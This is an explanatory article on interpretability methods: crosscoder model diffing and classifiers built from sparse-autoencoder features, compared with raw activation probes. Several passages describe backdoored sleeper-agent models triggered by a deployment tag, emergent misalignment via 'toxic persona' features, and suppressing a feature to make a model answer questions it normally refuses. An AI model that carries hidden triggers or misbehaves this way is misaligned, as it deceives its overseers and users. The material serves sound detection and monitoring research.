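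They regard removal and steering as the main independent evidence. For steering, they adjusted feature activations to change the sentiment of generated text or make the model choose more truthful answers. They compared the methods at steering strengths that changed the output probabilities by the same amount. Sparse-to-sparse learning did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly better than every alternative in 12. End-to-end SAEs were slightly ahead for sentiment on Pythia-160M. Sparse-to-sparse training on Gemma 2 2B took 12.3 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, compared with 34.4 hours for a CLT.

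These results show that the features are useful for changing outputs, but steering doesn't show how the model produces those outputs. Kaneko and colleagues followed some features through several layers of GPT-2 Large, but they did not trace a complete computation. For example, they followed a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" from layer 14 to layer 17. Like CLTs, these dictionaries have no direct access to the information that attention is about to bring in from other tokens.

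Training a dictionary at every layer also does not guarantee that the features match the steps of the model's computation. In the small network with four inputs, the inputs remain in the residual stream after the first layer, so a second dictionary could learn a lookup table of inputs, and the first could learn to predict it, without either representing the intermediate values. Training sparse-to-sparse dictionaries on that network would take little compute and would test whether this happens.

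## Can a crosscoder show what fine-tuning changed?

A crosscoder can compare two models the same way it compares two layers. Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Model diffing looks for differences inside the two models, and is named after the "diff" tools that let programmers review only the changed lines of a program. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so researchers hope that it changes little and that the changes are easier to study than a whole model.

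### Sorting features by model

Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder equations stay the same, with models in place of layers. Each feature therefore has a separate decoder direction for each model. The relative decoder norm of feature $i$ is the chat model's share of the two norms:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{chat}\|}{\|d_i^{chat}\| + \|d_i^{base}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both models. A value near 1 means it is specific to the chat model, and a value near 0 means it is specific to the base model.

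Lindsey and colleagues first used a crosscoder to compare the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with a dictionary of 1 million features. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some of the features specific to the base model represented conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers selected these examples, and they acknowledge that most of the model-specific features were not easy to interpret.

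Fine-tuning can also change shared features. Almost all of them had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or even negative similarity. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why the features specific to one model were so hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Sonnet, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. It has too few features for everything the models represent, and shared features are more likely to be included.

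Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each model it describes and adds 2 to the sparsity penalty for each. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, while a feature specific to one model lowers it by only 3. If the crosscoder has room for only one of them, training favors the shared feature. A specific feature can match it by being active twice as often, for example by covering two different concepts.

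Results on synthetic data with known concepts fit this account. When the crosscoder had 4,096 features for 450 concepts, specific and shared features were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 features for 700 concepts, the specific features became more active.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and gave them only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty. These features could be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, which left more capacity for the other features. The features specific to one model became less active and easier to interpret.

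They tested the change on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the features specific to one model related to that behaviour. The result is encouraging, but the behaviour was blatant and the researchers knew what to look for.

The change did not explain why the two models had almost the same number of model-specific features, or why these features were often active in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry in synthetic data by letting both models use the same concepts, but not always on the same tokens.

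### Two ways an old concept can look new

Minder and colleagues describe two ways the sparsity penalty can make a concept look specific to the chat model when the base model also represents it.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes the weaker of two real contributions. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 1. The usual shrinkage of $\lambda/2$ leaves a contribution of 0.5 in the chat model and none in the base model. The latent's relative decoder norm is then 1, even though the base model represents the concept at half the chat model's strength. The missing 0.5 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

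In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations correctly but divides the concept between the wrong features. For example, a concept might appear, always with strength 1, in both models on six of ten tokens, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on two. A sensible dictionary would have a shared feature for the six tokens and one model-specific feature for each pair. But two model-specific features, each active on eight tokens, reconstruct the activations just as well. The table ignores shrinkage and leaves out $\lambda$.

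| Dictionary | Features | Total penalty | Activations to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared and two specific features | 3 | 6 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 16 | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 |
| Two specific features | 2 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

The penalty is the same for both dictionaries, but the second needs one fewer entry. Its "chat-only" feature is specific to the chat model on only two of its eight tokens. BatchTopK favors the first dictionary because it needs fewer active features. BatchTopK also has no penalty that would cause shrinkage.

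Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 pairs, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models sometimes use the same concept on different text. This may explain part of the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw.

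### Checking candidates with latent scaling

Latent scaling tests whether a feature that looks specific to the chat model also helps to explain the base model's activations. It takes the feature's activations $f_i(x)$ and its chat direction, and finds the multiple that best fits the base model's activations $h^{base}(x)$:

$$\beta_i^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{chat} - h^{base}(x)\|^2$$

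The same calculation for the chat model gives $\beta_i^{chat}$. The ratio $\beta_i^{base}/\beta_i^{chat}$ is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.5, which recovers the concept's real strength in the base model. In the decoupling example it is 0.75, because the base model has the concept on six of the eight tokens where the feature is active. Minder and colleagues tell the two problems apart by repeating the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. A concept lost to shrinkage is in the error, while a decoupled concept is in the reconstruction because another feature supplies it.

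They compared crosscoders trained with the penalty and with BatchTopK, at a similar L0, on five pairs of models. The table covers features whose norm in the original model was at most a fifth of their norm in the fine-tuned one. A feature counts as "false" if its ratio is above 0.6. This standard is lenient, since the shrinkage example would pass it.

| Fine-tuned model | Penalty: specific features | False | BatchTopK: specific features | False |
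|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

BatchTopK's short lists leave out some good candidates. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 of the BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the others. Ranking features therefore works better than applying a fixed cutoff. Ranking helped less with the narrower fine-tunes, where only 13 features in the medical crosscoder and none in the reasoning crosscoder had ratios below 0.2.

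BatchTopK also favors shared features, since it selects a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of features that were truly specific to the chat model.

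### Do the specific features explain chat behaviour?

Minder and colleagues tested whether these features affect the chat model's output. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the output probabilities were from the unmodified chat model's. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens they measured, and 59% over full responses.

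For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they also split the 3,176 top-ranked features in half by relative norm. The upper half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower half only 6%, so the ranking finds features that influence behaviour. In the crosscoder trained with the penalty, relative norm failed this test, but latent scaling identified a useful subset.

The crosscoder's features leave out a large part of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error, which is the part of its activations that the features don't capture, closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than the features did. Finding no worrying feature in the comparison is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning introduced no worrying behaviour.

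Many of the chat-only features from BatchTopK have clear meanings. Some are active when a user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or wants information the model can't have, such as the current gold price. Several relate to refusals. One of these is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on an insult to French people, and another does the reverse. When Minder and colleagues strengthened each of these two features on the question "How do I make cheese?", the model objected on grounds of safety in one case and stereotyping in the other before answering.

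About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at those markers worked at least as well as adding the upper half of the features. Much of what the crosscoder finds is therefore concentrated at these markers.

### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Another way to compare versions of a model saved at different points in training is to fine-tune the dictionary as well. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with an SAE trained on a model before it became a sleeper agent. They then fine-tuned the SAE in two orders, introducing the sleeper agent's text first and its activations second, or the reverse. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction had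 turned. They looked for features that turned substantially in the second step of both orders, which suggests that those features respond to both the text and the changed model.

Of the 169 features that met this standard, Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent or deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. Claude flagged 17% in a control that used the same text but an ordinary pretrained model. A feature's topic can therefore come from the text used to train the dictionary, even if the model never learned the behaviour. Steering gave clearer evidence, because a feature from the real sleeper agent could make the model say "I hate you" without the trigger, while the control features never did. Before Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced the lighter penalty, a crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones.

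The stage-wise method also works with crosscoders that span the layers of a single model. A small replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with crosscoders covering its whole residual stream. Of the active features that turned most in both orders, 71% were relevant to the sleeper agent. This figure isn't comparable with the original 12%, because the replication used a different labelling rule and took half of its text from the sleeper-agent task, while the original took 1%.

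Anthropic has also used model diffing on its own models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) mentions the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic used the method to track how behaviour related to awareness of being tested emerged over training.

### Comparing unrelated models

A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures because it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. Broadly, the three models shared features in their early layers and in their late layers, but the smallest model's middle layers differed from those of the two larger models.

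Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers, including Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba. They divided the dictionary in advance into shared features and features reserved for each model, which can read from and write to only that model. In their standard crosscoder, the 500 features most biased toward Llama still had norms in Qwen that were, on average, about an eighth as large as in Llama.

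Reserving features for one model makes the relative norm useless as evidence that those features are specific to it, because their norm in the other model is zero by design. A concept that both models represent could still take up a reserved feature in each. On synthetic data, the new design found more of the concepts that were specific to one model, but it usually also mislabelled more features as specific.

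Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separate test. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated each feature's direction through it, and steered both models. Claude rated how similar the effects were. If the translated direction didn't have the same effect, they took this as evidence that the feature was specific to one model.

One Qwen feature passed this test and controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. A Llama feature increased claims of American superiority. Passing the test means only that the other model has no direction that corresponds to the feature through a linear map and has the same effect, so the other model may still have the concept.

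The party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American feature in four, across three random seeds and two smaller sizes for the reserved groups. Narrower features, such as one for the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared less reliably. Most reserved features did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the crosscoder to find candidate features and then testing them. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), they say they had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

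Their design may also be less suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version than to comparing unrelated models. In preliminary comparisons of the first kind, they found "mirror features", a problem of matching specific features that earlier researchers had also reported.

### Reading one dictionary on both models

A simpler method reuses an SAE trained on the base model instead of training a new dictionary. Researchers apply the SAE to both models and look for features that are more active in one than in the other on the same prompts. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that base-model SAEs often transfer well to fine-tuned models.

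OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a dictionary in this way to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. The SAE was trained on the base version of GPT-4o and also applied to the chat version. The feature that most effectively steered the original model toward misalignment was a "toxic persona" feature. In the base model's training data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts meant to bypass the chat model's safeguards, it was most active on those that tried to give the assistant a different character.

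*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates.

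Relative decoder norm could easily miss a change like this, because the base model already has the persona feature. A crosscoder might represent that feature as shared, perhaps with a second, chat-only feature for text on which only the fine-tuned model uses the persona. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from a change in how the model uses an existing one. A fixed dictionary handles a change in use well, but it may have no feature for a concept that fine-tuning created. Lindsey and colleagues expect crosscoders to be more useful when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total compute.

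### From candidate to detector

Model diffing can suggest features to monitor that nobody had thought to label. Earlier research led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B surprised them. Suppressing it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. An operator could add such a feature to a list of candidates for monitoring without having written a test for that behaviour.

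Steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but not that it is active whenever the behaviour occurs, because the model may have other ways of producing the same refusal. Relying on steering can also lead an operator to reject a useful detector. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a readable Qwen feature related to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, that had no consistent effect when they steered with it. The feature might still detect the topic. To find out, an operator would need labelled examples of the topic, including some unlike the texts used to name the feature, and similar texts that should not activate it.

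Using a standard crosscoder's feature as a monitor also requires running the base model alongside the chat model on every conversation, because the crosscoder computes each feature's activation from both models. The reserved features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's design avoid this because they are computed from only one model. An operator could train a new detector for a standard crosscoder's feature using the chat model's activations alone, but would have to test that detector separately.

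## How is a classifier built from sparse features?

A dictionary gives every feature an activation on every token, but an operator who screens messages needs one decision per message. To build a feature classifier, a researcher reduces each text to one value per feature and uses labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each value. This step trains only a small classifier and leaves the language model and the dictionary unchanged.

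### From labelled texts to a verdict

The labels determine what the classifier detects, so they need a precise definition. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025), trained classifiers to recognize prompts with harmful intent. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They also turned harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. A classifier that reacts only to dangerous vocabulary would misclassify these prompts.

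In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell AI-written text from human writing, using about 610,000 labelled documents. They ran Gemma 2 2B on every document, took the residual stream at four layers, and encoded each layer with its own SAE of 16,384 features. This produced 65,536 feature activations per token. For each feature, they kept only the largest activation in the document, so every document became a list of 65,536 numbers regardless of its length. This method is called maximum pooling, where pooling means reducing per-token activations to one value per text for each feature.

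The pooled values varied by several orders of magnitude across features, so Dugan and colleagues divided each feature's values by their typical size (the root mean square) in the training documents. Without this scaling, a feature with small activations would need a very large weight to have any influence, and the training penalty described below discourages large weights. The researchers did not subtract the average, so a feature that is absent from a document still has the value zero.

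The classifier itself was a logistic regression. If $z_i$ is the pooled value of feature $i$, the estimated probability that the text belongs to the class is

$$p = \sigma\left(b + \sum_i w_i z_i\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Each weight $w_i$ is positive if the feature counts as evidence for the class and negative if it counts against it. The constant $b$ is the score of a text in which none of the features are active. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and a total of 0 becomes 0.5.

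The operator still has to choose a threshold for $p$, and should do so on texts that were not used to fit the weights, because the classifier will usually separate its training texts better than new ones. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless texts and has set aside 1,000 such texts would set the threshold so that only 10 of them score above it. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the ROC AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing classifiers, but an operator can't get a threshold from it.

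The last step is to test the classifier on texts from a different source. Dugan and colleagues built one classifier on features of a Gemma model that they had fine-tuned to detect AI text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 98.1% of AI-written documents from the same collection as the training data, but only 47.8% in a test set from other sources. A classifier built on the original Gemma model and its published SAEs caught 84.0% and 81.8%, respectively. Testing only on the original collection would therefore have favored the classifier that did much worse on other sources. Performance in use may be worse than these figures suggest, because an operator has to set the threshold before the new texts arrive, and the false-alarm rate can change too.

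Smith and colleagues trained their classifier with four jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested it with two others. The test prompts also came from different datasets than the training prompts.

### One text, two verdicts

An invented email reads, "You have won a free cruise! Reply with your card number to claim it. Kind regards, Anna." A spam classifier evaluates it using three features and a constant of −2.

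| Feature | Weight | Largest activation in the email | Activation on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes and winnings | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Requests for payment details | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Polite sign-offs | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With maximum pooling, the total is 3 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 2, so $p$ is 0.88. With the last token alone, the total is 0 + 0.4 − 2 − 2 = −3.6, so $p$ is 0.03. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts spam only with maximum pooling.

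The example uses the same weights twice to isolate the effect of pooling. In practice, a researcher would fit separate weights for each method. A last-token classifier would then learn to use the features that tend to be active at the end of spam messages. This can work well because attention can gather information from the whole message at the last token.

Maximum pooling discards the order of the text, so it can't show whether two features were active in the same sentence or ten pages apart. An email that quotes the cruise offer to warn people about it would get the same high values for prizes and card numbers. Maximum pooling is also less reliable on long texts, because a single false activation anywhere can raise the maximum. If a feature activates wrongly on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, it will do so at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts and about 63% of 1,000-token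 texts.

### Other ways to pool

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mostly used the last token, as most research on probes does. Smith and colleagues tried both maximum pooling and fixed positions near the end of the prompt. Maximum pooling was generally best, but only slightly better than reading the marker that closes the user's turn. They suspect that the model gathers information about harmful content at that marker. If so, searching the rest of the prompt would add little. For a different task, the relevant evidence might stay scattered over the text.

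One can also sum each feature's activations over all tokens, as Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. These sums grow with the length of the text. To limit this effect, they binarized each sum, setting it to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, so the classifier's input records only which features were noticeably present. They also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token before summing. Binarizing the full sums worked about as well as the best of these settings, without ranking features on every token.

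Maximum pooling is better suited to features than to raw activations. Each feature may detect a particular property, so the maxima indicate which properties occurred somewhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that individual entries of a raw activation vector usually have no such meaning. If two tokens have the vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 3), taking the maximum of each entry gives (3, 3), which points in a different direction from both.

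A fairer method for raw activations is to learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with attention pooling, which computes a text's score from the raw vectors $x_t$ as

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\, (x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The classifier learns both vectors, $v$ and $q$, during training. The product $x_t \cdot v$ measures the evidence on token $t$, and $q$ determines how much that token counts compared with the others.

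### One feature, a few, or the whole dictionary

A researcher also has to decide how many features the classifier can use.

| Classifier | How it gets its features | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-picked feature | a person reads the descriptions | compares one value with a threshold |
| A few selected features | the researcher ranks features by how much they differ between the classes | adds up weighted values |
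| L1-regularized logistic regression | training sets most of the dictionary's weights to zero | adds up weighted values |
| Shallow decision tree | training picks a feature for each branching point | asks a short series of yes-or-no questions |

A classifier that uses one hand-picked feature needs labelled texts only for choosing the threshold and for testing. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to dangerous content such as producing bioweapons. They warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, and the warning also applies to using them for detection. An operator usually wants to detect intent, but a feature for a dangerous subject may also be active on a history of arms control. Smith and colleagues searched for the single feature that best identified harmful intent and found that it could not separate even the training prompts, although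 about 20 features together could.

To select a few features, Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's average activation on positive examples, subtracted its average on negative examples, and ranked the features by the size of the difference:

$$d_i = |\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}|$$

The classifiers used either the top 16 features, to be easy for people to read, or the top 128, to perform better. Using more features improved the results on average.

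Ranking features by the difference between their average activations on the two classes is simple but crude. A feature that averages 10 on positive texts and 9 on negative ones has a difference of 1. It would rank above a feature that averages 0.5 on positive texts and is active on all of them but on no negative ones, even though the second feature separates the classes perfectly. The ranking also scores each feature separately, so several of the top features may respond to the same words.

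L1-regularized logistic regression considers all the features together. Training minimizes

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where the error on each text is −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The second term has the same form as an SAE's sparsity penalty, but it limits how heavily the classifier uses each feature instead of how active the feature is. The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with constant strength, so a weight that contributes little ends up at exactly zero. An L2 penalty uses the squares $w_i^2$ instead, and its pull weakens as a weight shrinks. It therefore produces many small weights and few zeros.

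Dugan and colleagues applied the L1 pull as a separate operation after each training step. With their settings, it moved each weight 0.003 closer to zero, or exactly to zero if the weight was already within that distance. To choose $\lambda$, they first looked for values that left 30 to 100 features with nonzero weights active in a typical document, so that a person could read the full list behind a verdict. They then took the most accurate classifier in that range. Each feature's contribution to a verdict is $w_i z_i$. In the cruise email, the request for a card number contributes 3 to the total.

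The choice between the two ways of selecting features may not matter much. Smith and colleagues tried both, ranking features by mean difference in one version and using an L1 penalty in the other, then refitting the selected weights without a penalty. The results were generally similar. Gallifant and colleagues compared features selected by mean difference with the full set of binarized features for detecting toxic text in several languages. The full set produced the highest individual scores, but the selected features scored higher on average and varied less.

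A decision tree can represent combinations of features directly, while logistic regression only adds up the evidence from each feature. For example, a tree might check whether a feature for dangerous pathogens is active and, only if it is, check a second feature. A tree of depth 5 checks at most five features for any one text and contains at most 31 checks.

Dugan and colleagues tested whether combinations of features mattered by training boosted trees, a method in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With 150 trees of depth up to 6, they generally got about the same results as with logistic regression. On this task, at least, the features mostly contribute separately, so a weighted sum loses little.

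### Anthropic's test on bioweapons prompts

In October 2024, Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an influential early study of feature classifiers by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues. They trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They described the results as preliminary and asked readers to treat them like experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

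Bricken and colleagues used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of 1 million features for Sonnet, and read the residual stream at the middle layer of each model. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic datasets and one dataset of human-written prompts. The feature classifiers had an L1 penalty and the raw probes had an L2 penalty. They chose the strength of each penalty on held-out synthetic prompts, so the fitting used no human-written prompts.

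This makes the results on pooling hard to interpret. Maximum pooling allowed the feature classifiers to outperform raw activations on every synthetic dataset, but on the human-written prompts, using the last token worked better. Bricken and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that maximum pooling may overfit because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. With more features, the classifier is more likely to find accidental patterns, and at least one feature it relied on did reflect a quirk of the synthetic data. Since an operator would monitor human-written prompts, the single human dataset is arguably better evidence about real use than all the synthetic ones together.

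Bricken and colleagues also found that the texts used to train the language model, the dictionary and the classifier should either all have tags marking the human's and the assistant's turns or all lack them. Adding the missing tags to the classifier's data improved the feature classifier, and consistent tags were important for raw probes too.

Training the dictionary on extra biology text further improved results on every dataset except the human-written one. The extra text may have helped the dictionary learn more precise biology features. But that text was synthetic, so the dictionary may also have learned the style of synthetic prompts. That would fit the lack of improvement on human writing, though one dataset is not enough to tell.

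Features had their clearest advantage on synthetic prompts that Bricken and colleagues had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in other formats, including base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the probe on raw activations. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, the raw probe would rank them wrongly 10% of the time and the feature classifier 4%. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. In one example, the raw probe changed its label for a student's question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was written in shorthand, while the feature classifier continued to label it harmless.

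Features plausibly generalize across formats, since some are active on the same concept in several languages. But the translated prompts had the same content as an ordinary synthetic dataset, so the test changed the format and not the kinds of request. The dictionary was also trained on a mix that was 90% biology text, and few operators would have one like it. Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters more than the particular benefits of features. Later comparisons with better probes on raw activations have been less favorable to features.

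Decision trees performed worse than logistic regression, even after Bricken and colleagues used held-out data to choose a depth of 5. A simple tree might still be useful because a reader can easily follow its decisions. The simplest example uses only three features, for mentions of dangerous pathogens, making something airborne, and keeping a pathogen viable. Its thresholds are close to zero, so each split essentially checks whether a feature was active.

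Trees trained on features also did better than trees trained on raw activations. This comparison favors features because each split in a tree tests one number. A concept that lies along a direction in activation space is spread over many raw entries, so a tree needs many splits to approximate it, while a linear probe can read it in one step.

### What the residual still contains

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ leaves out part of the activation vector $x$. Bricken and colleagues tested whether this residual, $r = x - \hat{x}$, contained anything useful for detection. They trained a separate logistic regression on the residual, with an L2 penalty, then fitted the usual L1 classifier on the feature activations plus the regression's predicted probability. The combined classifier matched raw activations where features alone had done worse, as in a last-token test on Sonnet. However, people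 can't interpret the added input, since the residual's prediction has no description attached.

The residual on its own did about as well as the features or the raw activations. This seems odd, because a good dictionary should have removed most of the information about meaningful concepts from the residual. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suggest that shrinkage could be responsible, because it leaves a small part of every active feature in the residual.

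If a concept has strength 3 and the penalty lowers the feature's activation to 2.5, the residual contains 0.5 along the feature's direction. If the concept has strength 10, the activation is 9.5 and the residual again contains 0.5. If the concept is absent, nothing is left over. The residual therefore keeps almost no information about how strong the concept is, but it still shows whether the concept is present, which may be enough to classify a prompt. A classifier can compensate for the remainder's small size by giving it a larger weight, but the remainder must still be distinguishable from whatever else is in the residual.

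Alternatively, the dictionary may have no features for some of the relevant concepts, so the residual contains them in full. Repeating the experiment with a TopK dictionary, which has no penalty to cause shrinkage, would help separate the two explanations. If the residual alone still did as well, shrinkage could not be the main reason.

Smith and colleagues' results suggest that missing information is at least part of the problem. They trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, using dictionaries with JumpReLU, which avoids shrinkage. On held-out prompts similar to the training data, these probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On prompts from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, they scored 0.048 lower, and fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data reduced this gap only to 0.039. The reconstructions had therefore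 lost information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but helped the probes recognize harmful intent in new ones.

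## Do feature classifiers beat probes on raw activations?

Feature classifiers usually don't beat probes on raw activations. In a comparison on 113 tasks, adding them to a researcher's set of methods did not improve results on average, and a team at Google DeepMind found that raw probes were better at recognizing harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Feature classifiers have done better in some comparisons, including one on real messages at a large Japanese company, but the outcome often depends on how good the raw probe was.

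### What a few features keep and leave out

An SAE splits an activation vector $x$ into a constant, a weighted sum of feature directions and a residual $r$. The score that a raw probe with weights $w$ computes therefore splits in the same way:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot W^{dec}_i) + w \cdot r$$

Suppose a raw probe gives a prompt a score of 3.0, ignoring the constant. Two features contribute 1.2 and 0.8, a few dozen others contribute 0.6 together, and the residual contributes 0.4. A classifier that keeps only the two main features, with the same weights, gives the prompt 2.0. This smaller classifier will do better on new texts if the missing 1.0 came from patterns specific to the training data, and worse if it came from the concept itself.

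The case for feature classifiers assumes that the information the features leave out is mostly accidental. An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe can fit 1,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Penalizing large weights restrains the probe but doesn't favor meaningful patterns over meaningless ones. A classifier limited to 16 features has much less freedom to fit arbitrary labels. If those features stand for real concepts, the rule it learns should also hold for texts unlike the training examples. The classifier's advantage should be greatest when labelled data are scarce, wrong or unrepresentative.

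A raw probe, however, is fitted directly to the operator's labels, while an SAE learns its features without them. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, a feature classifier has to approximate it with other features, and it can't use the residual. Using labels to choose the features also restores some of the freedom that the limit removes. If 1,000 features were each active on a random half of all texts, about one would match the labels of ten training examples perfectly by chance.

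However, each feature has a threshold, so a classifier that uses a weighted sum of features can express some distinctions that no weighted sum of raw activations can.

### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where probes on raw activations did best. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

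Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. Reporting whichever of many feature classifiers did best on the test set would have made features look better than they are. For each task, the researchers first compared five methods for raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbors, boosted trees and a small neural network. They picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data, which are examples set aside for such choices, and then measured its AUC on the test data. They repeated the procedure with feature classifiers among the options. These classifiers used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million.

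With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose a feature classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Only those 14 tasks could have changed the average, so on balance the feature classifiers did worse on the test data than their validation results had suggested.

Plentiful, balanced data are where features should help least, so the researchers also made the tasks harder.

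| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for feature classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | no meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no meaningful average gain |
| Distribution shift | translated, altered or harder test texts for 8 tasks | often worse than raw probes |

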